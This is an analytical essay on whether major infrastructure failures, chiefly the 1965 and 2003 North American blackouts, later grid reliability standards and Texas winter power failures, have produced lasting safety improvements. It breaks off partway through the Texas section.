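# Whether major infrastructure incidents have reliably produced lasting hardening

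## What the claim says and how to test it

When a power grid, a gas network or a large computing service fails badly, an inquiry usually follows, then a list of repairs and often new rules. Engineers call the practical part of that response hardening, such as insulation on a pipe, a sensor on a line or better training for a control room crew. People often argue that this makes infrastructure safer, because each disaster exposes a weakness that somebody then repairs.

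The strong form of the claim is that major incidents reliably lead to hardening and that the gains last. Few people explicitly defend it for all infrastructure. The risk writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb comes closest in *Learning to Love Volatility* (2012), a Wall Street Journal essay reprinted as Farnam Street's *Five Rules to help you Learn to Love Volatility*. He wrote that the airline industry works so as to "make travel safer after every plane crash", since investigators find the cause and the industry removes it. His book *Antifragile*, in passages that *Book Review* (2013) reproduces, borrows another example from Henry Petroski, a historian of engineering. Without the Titanic, shipbuilders would have kept building larger liners, and the eventual disaster would have killed more people. Taleb thinks it beyond argument that the sinking saved more lives than were lost in it, but that is a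 strong conclusion to base on liners that nobody built. Petroski told the online magazine Faith & Leadership his more modest general view, that failures reveal weaknesses and help engineers make things stronger.

The weak form of the claim is that disasters often bring improvement for a time. The policy scholar Thomas Birkland, in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), studied aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes. He argued that awareness turns into policy only when the press pays attention, the problem matters to a large part of the public, advocacy groups exist, and somebody already has a policy idea. For electricity, *Electrical Blackouts*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology written after the 2003 blackout, supports the weak form and undercuts the strong one. It argues that big advances in controlling complex systems often come only after an accident creates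 an opportunity for new policy. But it also reports that the United States still had a blackout of half a million homes or more about every four months, with no significant improvement in the almost 40 years since the great blackout of 1965.

A related argument relies more on punishment than on inquiry. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* points to self-driving cars, where commercial success has gone with safety. Cruise lost its license and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The sample is small, with only four companies including Tesla. The essay also says that this kind of correction requires people to be able to trace the harm to a product. They can do so after a car crash but mostly cannot with social media feeds, where neither markets nor regulators have corrected much. Infrastructure falls between the two, because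 a power outage is obvious but investigators may need months to establish its cause.

### Systems in which errors spread

Taleb puts a limit on his own claim. One plane crash does not bring down other planes, so the error stays small next to the system that learns from it. In linked systems errors spread and compound; his example is banking, where he thinks every failure weakens the rest. An electricity grid is a linked system in just this sense, so the aviation case does not carry over to it without further argument. (Nor does it follow that grids cannot learn. A grid can collapse in one piece and its owners can still repair the cause.)

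The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. Operators track that balance through the frequency, the number of cycles alternating current completes per second, which is 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. Large generators spin in step with it. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning machines supply the difference from their own energy and slow down, so the frequency falls across the whole grid. Automatic controls at other plants then raise their output. If the controls respond too slowly, protective equipment disconnects generators before low speed damages them, which makes the shortage worse.

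Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines, is more local. Operators keep it within limits using reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but sustains the electric and magnetic fields in lines, motors and transformers. Voltage falls when heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and rises when lightly loaded lines produce it. Equipment disconnects if the voltage gets too high or too low. Because reactive power travels poorly over long distances, a region with plenty of generation can still lose control of its voltage.

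Grid companies plan for breakdowns with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single major component. Suppose three identical lines feed a city that draws 180 units of power, and each line can carry 100. Each line carries 60. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each and the rule holds. If the city draws 240, each line carries 80, which is within its limit, but losing one would put 120 on each of the others. The grid therefore violates the rule even though nothing has failed. To catch this, control rooms run contingency analysis, a computer calculation of what each possible next failure would do. They need to run it again after every loss because the remaining grid has less spare capacity.

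If a line fails while the city draws 240, the other two are overloaded. Protective switches disconnect one of them, and the last line, which now has to carry all 240, fails too. Engineers call this a cascade, a sequence in which one failure overloads or disconnects other parts, which then fail in turn. The remedy is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. If an operator cuts 40 units of demand quickly enough, the two lines only have to carry 200, and five-sixths of the city keeps its power. Some grids shed load automatically when frequency falls, while others depend on an operator's order. When a grid is short of generation rather than lines, the cuts may have to last for days, as they did in the 2021 Texas failure.

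Cascades also occur in cloud computing, the renting of computing power from a provider's data centers. A cloud service has a part that serves customers and a control plane, the software that directs that part by starting new machines, routing traffic and distributing settings. Because the control plane reaches everything, one bad instruction from it can disable machines on several continents within minutes, and the tools engineers need for the repair may depend on the same broken software. The usual protection is a staged rollout, in which the company releases a change to a few machines first and widens the release only if nothing breaks. This works if the fault appears early and on those first machines, and if every kind of change goes through the stages.

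After an outage, many providers publish a postmortem, a written account of what happened, why it happened and what they promise to fix. Postmortems can be franker than official inquiries and come out much sooner. But the company that failed writes the postmortem itself, and outsiders can seldom check whether it made the promised repairs.

### From a frozen valve to a lasting repair

The learning loop that leads from a failure to a safer system has seven stages: incident, cause, recommendation, obligation, installation, verification and retention. It can break at any of them. In a hypothetical example, a gas-fired power plant in a warm region shuts down on a January night because a valve freezes on the pipe that feeds water to the boiler.

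The first possible failure is that nobody properly records the incident. A frozen valve thaws by noon, the plant restarts, and the log lists "equipment failure" without mentioning the cold. An engineer who looks for the cause may stop at the ice. A better inquiry would show that a circuit breaker had cut power to the pipe's heating cable in November and that nobody was responsible for checking the cable. The recommendation can then be too narrow (insulate this valve) or too vague (prepare better for winter), when the plant needs heat and insulation on every exposed valve and a yearly check of the cables. Engineers call this kind of freeze protection for power plants and gas equipment "winterization".

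So far the plant has only advice. At the obligation stage, someone with the power to insist turns that advice into a duty with a deadline. This might be the plant's owner, or a regulator acting through a reliability standard, which is a written rule for grid companies that may be voluntary or carry penalties. Without an obligation, the work competes with everything else in the budget. Failures at the installation stage are harder to notice. For example, the contractor fits cables to the 30 valves on the drawings but misses the six that a later crew added. At the verification stage, an inspector may confirm that the cables exist without switching them on or testing them in a cold wind. Even if the fix works, the loop can still fail at the retention stage. Six summers later, a crew might strip the insulation to repair a leak and not put it back, after the engineer who would have noticed has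 retired.

In *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) estimated how much learning is lost along a similar chain, which they divided into 11 steps and four stages. They analyzed answers from 303 safety professionals at Dutch organizations. Of these, 65 percent thought their organization investigated incidents well, 60 percent that it planned its response well, 51 percent that it carried out the plan well and 38 percent that it evaluated the result well. Because each stage depends on the one before, the researchers multiplied the shares (the product is about 7.6 percent) and concluded that organizations used less than a tenth of what they could have learned.

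That figure probably understates the share of organizations that do everything well. Multiplying the four answers treats them as independent, but a company that investigates carefully is likely to evaluate carefully too. If every good evaluator were also good at the earlier stages, the share would be 38 percent. The survey also relies on opinion and covers safety incidents in general, most of which did not involve power grids.

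Where the losses occur is more useful to know than their total. Respondents most often named evaluation as the main bottleneck. Their comments explained that organizations checked whether someone had carried out the remedy but not whether it worked, like the inspector at the invented plant who sees the cable and ticks the box. In case studies of three companies, Drupsteen and colleagues found no instance of anyone evaluating whether an action prevented later incidents. The Dutch model ends at evaluation, so it has no figure for what companies lose in the years afterwards.

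Governments lose lessons earlier in the chain. Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013) sorts official responses into five patterns. In the first, officials change policy at once without studying the event. In the second, they publish an inquiry that states the obvious or covers their tracks. In the third, they adopt changes that have little to do with what investigators recommended. In the fourth, a careful investigation leads nowhere because of cost, delay or opposition. Birkland puts some aviation safety investigations here, which counts against Taleb's claim about "every plane crash". Only the fifth pattern has a careful inquiry that produces a matching change, as when NASA tightened its inspections of heat shields after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Birkland says reports bring real learning "not very often",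 but his short paper gives examples of the patterns without counting them, and he doesn't follow even the Columbia change past its adoption.

Lasting hardening means a change made after an incident that is still in force, and works, when comparable stress returns. Adoption alone is therefore not enough. The tests are whether the responsible body adopted the fix, whether the fix was still in force at the next comparable stress, and whether it worked then. Documents are usually enough to answer the first question. The second requires inspection records, and the third can be answered only after comparable stress recurs.

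Deciding whether a later event is "comparable" takes judgment. For the valve, a comparable freeze would be similar in temperature, wind and duration. If no such freeze has occurred, the fix counts as untested rather than as a success or a failure. The result also depends on whether one is judging the valve or the plant. The heated valve may work through the next freeze while the gas supply fails, so that the repair passes but the city still loses power. The strong form of the claim requires fixes to pass all three tests after nearly every major incident, while the weak form allows a good many failures.

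### Why a quiet decade proves little

Because severe events are rare, a quiet decade after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose that an unrepaired plant has a one in ten chance of freezing up each winter, and that winters are independent of one another. The chance of ten quiet winters in a row is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. A perfect repair would make the quiet decade certain, so observing one favours "perfect repair" over "useless repair" by less than three to one. If the repair merely halves the risk, the chance of a quiet decade is about 60 percent, which favours it over a useless repair by only 1.7 to one. The chance of an unrepaired plant having only quiet winters falls below 5 percent after 29 winters. *Book Review* reproduces passages in which Taleb warns against mistaking an absence of evidence of harm for evidence that no harm is coming,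 although his confidence about plane crashes might suggest he would be less cautious.

The stress also changes from one event to the next. If a plant failed at minus 15 degrees Celsius and later ran through a night at minus 8, that is only weak evidence that it was hardened. In other cases the stress increases. Issues in Science and Technology reports that the number of times the US transmission grid could not deliver power that buyers had contracted for rose from 50 in 1997 to 1,494 in 2002, as restructured markets sent electricity over longer distances. If the strain on the grid was growing like that, the rate of blackouts might have stayed the same even though some repairs worked. The flat trend is still evidence against the idea that disasters made the grid as a whole safer, but it is weaker evidence of whether particular fixes held.

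A fix can also succeed without leaving visible evidence. Project Impact, a program that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency created in 1997, built local partnerships to reduce damage before disasters struck. Few disasters tested it, as Birkland recounts in *Lessons of Disaster*. In 2001 an earthquake hit near Olympia, Washington, and supporters credited the program for the light damage in Seattle, where it had active local advocates. The Bush administration ended the program that same year, calling it ineffective, and members of Congress tried and failed to restore $25 million for it. Its defenders could not prove their case, because the program's record was short and nobody knew how much damage the earthquake would have done in Seattle without it.

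Comparing plants within a single event avoids part of this problem. If one storm hits forty plants on the same night, and half of them had installed valve heating after the last freeze, the difference in how the two halves perform is better evidence than decades without an incident at any one plant. It is still imperfect, since owners who heat their valves probably look after the rest of the plant as well.

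## The North American blackouts of 1965 and 2003

The electricity grid that links eastern Canada with the eastern United States failed over a wide area in November 1965 and again in August 2003. Investigators reconstructed both failures almost second by second and examined several blackouts in between, which makes it possible to follow individual fixes from one emergency to the next. These fixes have a mixed record of making the grid safer. The 1965 blackout, for example, started in a device that engineers had altered after an earlier blackout.

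### A backup relay at Niagara

The Federal Power Commission (1965), a US agency with limited powers over the electricity industry, needed six days to trace the 1965 blackout to a backup relay, because no broken equipment showed where it had started. The relay was at the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric station on the Niagara River, which sent power north to the Toronto area over five lines. On each line, a primary relay measured the flow of electricity and, if the readings suggested a fault such as a short circuit, triggered a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. A backup relay stood by in case the primary relay or the breaker failed.

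Ontario Hydro, the utility that ran the station, had installed the backup relays in 1951. Five years later, a fault occurred on one of the lines and its breaker failed to open. Beck lost all its generation, and parts of Ontario and northwestern New York lost power. After reconsidering its protection, the company modified the relays in January 1963 to also disconnect a line whose breaker had stuck. To detect faults far down the line, the relays had to respond to a power flow well below what the line could safely carry. The engineers set the threshold at about 375 megawatts (MW), much more than the lines were carrying at the time.

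By the autumn of 1965, breakdowns at a new steam plant had forced Ontario to import more power from the United States, and winter demand was building. The average flow on one of five transmission lines had reached 356 MW, and a relay was set to disconnect that line at 375 MW. The operators did not know about this setting. At 5:16 p.m. on November 9, an ordinary fluctuation pushed the flow to 375 MW, and the relay disconnected the line, although it had no fault. The other four lines took over its load, exceeded their own relay settings and disconnected too, all within about two and a half seconds.

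About 1,500 MW that had been serving the Toronto area reversed direction and surged into New York State. The lines there could not carry it, and within four seconds the regional grid had broken into separate pieces. The piece around Niagara had too much generation, so its machines sped up and the steam plants shut down to protect their turbines. Farther east, New England and southeastern New York were short by roughly 1,100 MW. They had about 1,650 MW of reserve in machines that were already running, but most of it was in steam plants, which raise their output slowly. Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility, had about 350 MW of its reserve in one huge generator, which increased its output by only 110 MW before the system failed.

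Consolidated Edison's operator had a few minutes to act and full authority to cut off customers or disconnect from neighboring utilities, but he had no standing instruction on the frequency at which to do either. The Federal Power Commission thought that timely load shedding might have kept the power on in much of the city. Most of southern New York and lower New England had lost power by 5:28, and the blackout affected about 30 million people, some for 13 hours.

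### Councils instead of a law

The Commission sent its first report to President Johnson less than a month after the blackout. It had found that seven to twelve minutes passed between the first disturbance and the collapse in New England and southern New York, which might be too little time for people to disconnect customers by telephone and remote switch. It wanted either automatic equipment or much better information and more precise instructions for operators. Automatic load shedding uses relays to disconnect blocks of customers as the frequency drops past preset levels.

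When the Commission surveyed the utilities four days after the blackout, most saw no need to change the design or operation of their systems until their studies were finished. Most of those with major outages did plan new ways to restart dead plants, such as standby diesel generators. The Commission thought that, with the improvements it proposed, a recurrence could become too unlikely to be a major worry.

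The full report on the 1965 blackout arrived 20 months later. Its three volumes contained 34 recommendations, and their main theme was that companies should plan and run the large-scale grid together (Friedlander, 1968, *Prevention of power failures*). The industry chose to do this through its own organizations. Utilities set up regional reliability councils and, in 1968, the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC coordinated the regions and issued criteria and guides, which companies followed voluntarily.

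A binding law seemed close for a while. The Commission had pointed out in 1965 that it had no specific responsibility for the reliability of the interstate power industry. On June 5, 1967, much of the mid-Atlantic region lost power. Senators questioned the Commission's chairman on June 6, and the Commission sent them a draft Electric Power Reliability Act on June 8; both the hearing and the draft are in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Mid-Atlantic Power Failure of June 5, 1967* (1967). Congress did not pass the act, although the President had asked for the draft, according to the committee's *Electric Power Reliability* (1968).

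John Carver, a member of the Commission, described how the effort stalled. In *Electric Power Reliability*, Carver (1969) doubted that there would have been a determined drive for a law if the second blackout had not come so soon after the first. The Congress sitting in November 1965 had produced one bill, and the next had nine. But the bills came to serve other causes too. Senators were already arguing about a power line near the Antietam battlefield in Maryland, so the reliability bill came to include a federal council on the environment, which would have added a slow new layer of review. By June 1969 neither the Commission nor the administration had a bill before Congress.

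Carver also thought the proposals were aimed at the wrong thing, because they prescribed forms of cooperation and mostly left the regional councils to settle the conflicts among almost 500 investor-owned power companies, more than 2,000 public systems, about 1,000 cooperatives and some 40 federal systems. He did want legislation, and called for a body to set and review technical standards. He also suggested that a public agency might specify who should lose power first in a shortage, which none of the bills attempted. The industry saw less urgency, and the president of its trade association told Congress that customers had electricity 99.98 percent of the time. That allows about an hour and three-quarters without power per year, which is a good average but a poor measure of an outage that affects 30 million people on the same night.

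All of Birkland's conditions for turning a disaster into policy, from press attention to an available idea, were arguably present in 1967, but the attempt still failed. Funding improvements was easier than obtaining the legal authority to require them. Carver reported that companies in the blacked-out areas had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to improvements and that utilities elsewhere had committed similar sums. Utilities in many places had therefore installed improvements without being required to.

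### New York in 1977 and the West in 1996

New York City lost power again on July 13, 1977. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), lightning first struck two lines on the same tower north of the city. This cut off a generator at the Indian Point nuclear plant and an import line, a total loss of 1,310 MW. Lightning struck again 18 and a half minutes later. After that, a bent relay contact caused the loss of another line, an overloaded line sagged into a tree, and equipment failed on a connection that was bringing in 1,150 MW. About an hour after the first strike, Consolidated Edison's system was isolated with too little generation, and it collapsed.

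The reforms that followed the 1965 blackout largely met one of their aims, which was to confine a failure. The 1977 blackout affected 9 million people in one utility's territory, while the 1965 blackout had crossed several states and an international border. But the dispatcher in 1977 had about an hour to act, five times as long as in 1965, and the city still lost power. The task force reviewed several blackouts and noted that operators were reluctant to cut off customers even when a disturbance threatened the whole system. Restoration had not improved either. After the 1965 blackout, Consolidated Edison's chief operating engineer had told the Federal Power Commission that, given another opportunity, the company could halve the restoration time of about thirteen and a half hours. In 1977, restoration took up to 26 hours. The two blackouts differed in what broke and in how much help was available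 from neighboring systems, so these times are a poor measure of competence.

The western grid also had a series of failures. In December 1982, high winds brought down a transmission tower, and more than 5 million people lost power. Engineers had designed an automatic scheme to split the grid into two islands in such an emergency, but its parts acted too late and the grid split into four. Operators also struggled to interpret the volume of data on their screens.

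On July 2, 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree and disconnected, and a faulty relay action removed the parallel line at almost the same moment. Two of the four generators at a large power plant then disconnected. The grid held for 23 seconds before it broke apart, and 2 million people lost power. Conditions were similar the next day, and the voltage again began to collapse around Boise, but this time the operator contained the disturbance by manually cutting off some customers. The two days make a good comparison because the season and the equipment were the same and the initial trouble was similar. However, an operator who had not watched the previous day's blackout might not have acted as quickly.

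The lesson about trees spread more slowly. On August 10, less than six weeks later, three lines in the Northwest sagged into trees in hot weather, though two of them were only lightly loaded. After the first two disconnected, operators did not realize for about an hour that the grid was no longer secure, because nobody had done the studies needed to determine what to adjust. The grid broke into four islands, and the West lost more than 28,000 MW of consumption, the largest loss among the pre-2003 failures that the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reviewed. The blackout affected 7.5 million people, fewer than those of 1965 and 1977.

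Existing equipment could have prevented much of that loss. The West had an automatic safety-net scheme that would have caused a smaller, controlled outage to prevent a larger one, but it had been taken out of service. The task force estimated that with the scheme working, the loss would have been less than 7,200 MW, about a quarter of what occurred. In the terms of the learning loop, the fix was installed but not retained. Its owners have since returned it to service.

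### The afternoon of August 14, 2003

The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. An organization called MISO oversaw the grid in much of the Midwest, and another, PJM, oversaw the area to its east. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, published in July 2004, presents the causes identified by the industry's own inquiry. The investigators counted something as a cause only if the blackout could not have happened without it.

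At 2:14 p.m. the program that produced alarms in FirstEnergy's control room got stuck in an endless loop. It did not report its own failure, and the company had no other software to monitor it. The computer support staff learned of a problem only at 2:54, when a second server failed. They restarted the servers but did not fully test the alarm program, which was still stuck, and they did not tell the operators. A proper test could have exposed the fault by 3:08. The operators went more than 90 minutes without an alarm before they began to suspect a problem, although on a typical day they would have received scores of routine alarms in that time.

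At 3:05 the Chamberlin-Harding high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected. From then on FirstEnergy's grid violated the N-1 rule, because losing the Perry nuclear unit would have pushed at least one line past its emergency limit. Nobody in the control room knew, because FirstEnergy did not run contingency analysis automatically every few minutes and its staff did not routinely run it by hand.

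MISO could have warned them, but its tools were not working either. Contingency analysis depends on a state estimator, a program that combines thousands of measurements into a consistent picture of the grid. MISO's estimator was still under development and could not reach a solution after lines elsewhere in the region disconnected at 12:12 and 2:02. MISO then used another monitoring tool, but nobody was required to update its line outage data in real time. With current data, that tool would have shown a dangerous condition in Ohio as early as 3:10.

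Two more of FirstEnergy's main lines then touched trees and failed. NERC concluded that the three losses, all on a calm day, were not independent of one another. The company had let trees grow too close to all three lines. The N-1 rule offers little protection against this, because neglected trees give several lines the same defect, and heavy demand on a hot afternoon makes them all sag at once. NERC's investigators blamed whoever was supposed to manage the trees, writing that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose".

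The power moved onto smaller lines around Cleveland and Akron, which began to fail in turn. By 3:48 PJM had noticed that another important line, Sammis-Star, might overload. But PJM and MISO had no effective procedure for handling a danger that one saw in the other's area, and the warning led to no action. Sammis-Star disconnected at 4:05:57. NERC judged that the equipment then in place could hardly have stopped the cascade after that moment. For most of the hour since the first tree contact, operators could still have reduced the load on the lines, if necessary by cutting off customers in Ohio.

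The rest of the collapse took seven minutes. Lines disconnected across Ohio and Michigan, power surged around Lake Erie by other routes, and at 4:10:45 the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid. Backup relays with a long reach helped spread the failure, and one had started the 1965 blackout. These relays divide the voltage on a line by the current to estimate, in ohms, how far away a fault is. When a line is heavily loaded and its voltage is falling, the result shrinks and can look like a distant short circuit. In that case, the relay disconnects a line that the grid badly needs.

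Consumers Power, a Michigan utility, reduced one such setting from 88 ohms to 55 soon after the blackout, without waiting for a rule. On a 345-kilovolt line at normal voltage, and ignoring the angle between voltage and current, 88 ohms corresponds to a load of about 1,350 MW and 55 ohms to about 2,160 MW. The change left much more room for a temporary overload.

The 2003 blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of electricity demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

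Load shedding had mixed results in 2003. Automatic relays disconnected customers in the isolated parts of the Northeast grid, as engineers had wanted since 1965, but most of those parts lost power anyway because too many generators had also disconnected. In New England, which had separated from the rest of the grid, operators manually cut about 500 MW of load in southwest Connecticut and elsewhere by 4:40 p.m., which helped keep most of the region running. An isolated part of the grid in western New York, with 5,700 MW of demand, also stayed in service. Hydroelectric plants at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence River kept it stable, and crews used it as the starting point for restoring power to both New York and Ontario.

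### Advice that nobody tracked

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force compared the blackout of August 14, 2003, with seven earlier episodes. These were the blackouts of 1965, 1977 and 1982, two in 1996, a lightning-triggered outage in the upper Midwest in 1998 that affected 152,000 people, and the summer of 1999, when emergency measures narrowly prevented a voltage collapse in the mid-Atlantic region. Many of the problems seen in 2003 had appeared before, including tree contact with power lines, poor operator training, badly coordinated relays, operators who could not see enough of the grid, operation outside safe limits, and failure to alert neighboring systems. The task force considered three problems new in 2003, namely the failure of a control room's computer system, the lack of an adequate backup for it, and the inability to see conditions in neighboring regions.

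The earlier inquiries had often recommended remedies for the same weaknesses, some of them in considerable detail.

| Earlier advice, as listed by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force | The situation in August 2003, according to NERC |
|---|---|
| Put up a board in the control room that shows which lines are working and how heavily they are loaded | FirstEnergy's operators had no effective overview once the alarms failed |
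| Have computers check continually which further failures would be critical | FirstEnergy had no effective automatic check and did not run one by hand |
| Trim trees preventively, and look carefully at any budget cut that means fewer patrols | Trees stood within the minimum safe distance of three major lines |
| Test in the field how much reactive power each generator can supply | Data on generators in the Ohio region were inaccurate for lack of field testing |
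| Record disturbances with synchronized clocks | A lack of synchronized recorders made the events very difficult to reconstruct |

NERC admitted that it and some of the regional councils had no systematic way of tracking whether anyone had carried out the earlier recommendations. Its compliance checks were also weak. It left much of the work to the regional councils, which treated violations as confidential and did not give NERC details of who had broken which rule. States, provinces and utilities each used their own standards for how far trees must be from a power line.

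FirstEnergy also lost some of its predecessor's knowledge of the Ohio grid. Centerior, which operated the Cleveland area's grid before 1998, had used stricter limits for low voltage. FirstEnergy relaxed them in 1999 and disclosed the change in a routine filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the successor to the Federal Power Commission, but nobody challenged it. The company also failed to retain what earlier studies had shown about the risk of a voltage collapse around Cleveland and Akron. NERC did not count this among the causes of the blackout, but it considered the area to have been close to a different blackout.

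These comparisons show that lessons did not spread reliably. The weaknesses were known and the remedies were written down, but companies were largely free to decide whether to adopt them. The comparisons do not show that the earlier fixes failed everywhere, because the task force compared only blackouts, and a utility that had prevented one by trimming its trees and training its operators would not appear on its list. The grid had also become harder to run, since companies had undertaken almost no major transmission projects for 10 to 15 years and were sending more power over existing lines.

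### From a voluntary rule to a fine

People in the industry understood this problem before the 2003 blackout. In June 2001 a witness told the U.S. Senate that changes in the electricity industry had increased both the incentive to break NERC's rules and the number of violations. Competition had given companies a reason to move more power over the same lines. NERC now wanted the government to oversee the reliability of the transmission grid, because FERC had no legal authority to set and enforce mandatory standards.

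The investigations moved quickly after the August 2003 blackout. NERC's archive of its work includes an interim report on the causes dated November 19, recommendations that its board approved on February 10, 2004, and a March study of tree management. In the covering letter to its final report that spring, the U.S.-Canada task force called "first and foremost" for compliance with reliability rules to be made mandatory, with substantial penalties.

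The Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave FERC authority over the reliability of the large-scale grid and provided for a single organization to write standards, which become binding in the United States once FERC approves them. FERC gave the job to NERC in 2006. Canadian provinces made their own arrangements. According to NERC's *Milestones*, the first enforceable standards took effect on June 18, 2007, with possible fines of up to $1 million a day.

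The first enforceable standards came almost four years after the 2003 blackout and 40 years after the draft bill of 1967. The 2003 blackout did lead to a law, as advocates of the strong claim could fairly point out. But the 1965 blackout had led to much the same proposal without a law, and the blackouts in between had not changed that. The timing of the law seems to have depended as much on politics as on what engineers had learned.

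### Trees, relays and training

The new standards made some of the most frequently repeated advice mandatory. The vegetation standard covers the main high-voltage lines and some lower-voltage lines of special importance. Owners must inspect these lines regularly and keep vegetation outside a minimum distance from the wires, allowing for sag and sway. A heavily loaded wire heats up, lengthens and sags, so a tree that is a safe distance away on a cool morning may be too close by the afternoon. Under later versions of the standard, regulators can treat a tree inside the minimum distance as a violation even if it hasn't caused an outage.

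The relay standard deals with the weakness that appeared at Niagara in 1965 and in Ohio and Michigan in 2003. It requires owners to set relays so that they still detect faults but tolerate loads well above a line's normal rating, which gives operators time to respond. On the lines it covers, the standard would not allow a setting like the one at the Beck station, which was far below what the line could carry. Other standards require control room operators to be certified and regularly trained, including for emergencies. They also make clear that operators have the authority to cut off customers, an authority that operators in 1965 and 1977 had but did not use in time.

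It is harder to establish whether the tree standard reduced outages than whether line owners follow it. NERC began collecting reports of tree contacts across the continent only after the 2003 blackout, so there is no uniform earlier data to compare them with. Trees that grow into a line also have to be counted separately from trees that a storm blows onto it from outside the owner's strip of land, because trimming prevents the first kind of contact but does little about the second.

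Large blackouts provide a cruder test of the tree standard. Trees played a part in four of the major failures on the task force's list, in 1977, twice in 1996 and in 2003, and no comparable North American cascade began with tree contacts in the following 20 years. Four failures in the 38 years from 1965 to 2003 is about one per decade. If that rate had continued and the events were independent, the chance of none in 20 years would be about 12 percent, or 21 percent if the two western outages of 1996 count as one episode. This is modest evidence for the standard, though luck or better control rooms could also have contributed to the improvement. The mechanism is more convincing than the statistics, because cutting down trees near power lines directly prevents contact.

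### Southern California, September 2011

A blackout in the Southwest tested the standards four years after they became enforceable. On September 8, 2011, a technician missed a step while switching equipment at a substation near Yuma, Arizona, and a major line carrying power toward San Diego disconnected. The electricity shifted to other routes, where lines and transformers overloaded and disconnected. San Diego lost power eleven minutes later, and the blackout affected about 2.7 million customers across Arizona, southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California.

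The loss of a single line had blacked out a region, the kind of failure the N-1 rule is meant to prevent. FERC and NERC investigated together and reported the following spring that the grid had not been in a condition to survive the loss of that line, and that operators had not known it. In their advance studies, the companies had given too little attention to neighboring grids and to lower-voltage lines that ran alongside the main ones. Several operators lacked tools to see in real time what was happening outside their own territory or what the next failure would do. The investigators noted that poor planning studies and poor awareness had also been underlying causes of the 2003 blackout. They also criticized relay settings, because some transformers disconnected before operators had time to reduce the load on them.

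Trees played no part in the 2011 blackout. That is consistent with the success of the tree standard, but it is weak evidence, because the line that failed ran through desert. The more troubling finding is that operators again lacked awareness of their system, even though binding rules, backed by fines, required it by then. The same weakness had appeared in 1965, when Ontario's operators did not know their relay's setting, and in 1982, 1996 and 2003. Awareness is harder to regulate than tree clearance because an inspector can measure the distance from a branch to a wire, but what a computer model leaves out may become obvious only after the missing part fails.

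Enforcement at least had consequences that a voluntary system could not have produced. FERC reached settlements with several of the organizations involved, some of which paid penalties and agreed to improve their planning and monitoring. The 2005 law has lasted, and NERC and FERC have also used it to address hazards that had little to do with the 2003 blackout, including cold weather. The standards on trees, relays and training were revised several times and remained in force into the mid-2020s.

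The fixes made after the 2003 blackout have had different results. The legal authority has lasted and worked as intended. The tree standard has lasted and probably worked, although no later hot summer has tested the whole 2003 grid in the same way. The results for relays are less certain because protection settings helped spread the 2011 failure on equipment that the early rules did not fully cover. The attempt to give operators a reliable view of their neighbors' grids failed its first large test in 2011, and the changes made after that have not yet faced a comparable test.

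## Texas winter power failures from 1989 to 2026

Texas is a more direct test of repairs than the eastern grid because the same kind of weather has returned several times. Severe cold disabled power plants there in December 1989, February 2011 and February 2021, and each time grid operators had to cut off customers. Most of the state has its own grid with only weak links to its neighbors, so it can import little power in an emergency. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs this grid but does not own the power plants. It can order controlled outages within minutes, but for most of this period no one could require plant owners to protect their equipment from the cold, for example by insulating pipes.

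### How cold stops power plants and gas wells

Power plants in cold climates usually have their boilers and turbines indoors. In Texas, engineers leave much of this equipment outdoors to keep heat from building up around it in summer. This design works well for most of the year, but it exposes pipes and instruments to freezing wind.

Sensing lines failed more often than any other part in 2011. These narrow tubes of still water carry pressure from a tank or boiler to a measuring instrument. A plant can measure the water level in a boiler's steam drum by comparing the pressure in two sensing lines, one connected to the bottom of the drum and one to the top. If the water in either line freezes, the instrument gives a false reading, and automatic protection may shut down a plant whose boiler is working properly. FERC and NERC's *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather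 Event* (2011) counts 43 ERCOT units that shut down because of frozen steam drum lines alone, including a 785 MW coal unit where ice caused a false high-water reading.

Plants usually protect equipment from freezing with insulation and electric heating cables (known as heat tracing), which need regular attention. The Ingleside plant had heating cables on its sensing lines, but circuit breakers had cut the power to them, and the plant lost two units. At another plant, workers had unplugged the hydraulic oil heaters in the summer of 2009 to prevent overheating, and the heaters were still unplugged in February 2011.

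Cold also makes valves sluggish. At one plant, workers trying to free a frozen valve closed it completely by mistake, and the plant lost 307 MW. Wind turbines stop when ice forms on their blades, or when the air or lubricating oil is too cold to run safely. In the 2011 freeze, frozen sensing lines accounted for about 35 percent of the electricity lost from failed plants across the Southwest, and ice on turbine blades accounted for about 4 percent.

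Natural gas comes out of the ground with a little water, which can freeze in severe cold and block the well. The industry calls this a freeze-off. Wells also stop when icy roads keep trucks from collecting the wastewater, because a full tank triggers an automatic shutdown. After the 2011 freeze, producers argued that because of these shutdowns, better winterization would not prevent a significant part of the production losses.

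Power plants and gas wells can disable each other because many Texas power plants burn gas, and many gas companies run their pumps and compressors on electricity. When plants fail in a freeze, ERCOT cuts power to some customers. If the cuts reach the pumps and compressors, gas pressure falls, more plants run short of fuel, and ERCOT has to cut off more customers. Restoring the electricity does not immediately restore the gas. ConocoPhillips reported that when its electric pumps stopped in 2011, the oil in its wells congealed, and then the wells and the pipes leading from them froze. Power cuts caused 29 percent of the production losses that large producers reported in the Permian Basin of West Texas, and 27 percent around Fort Worth.

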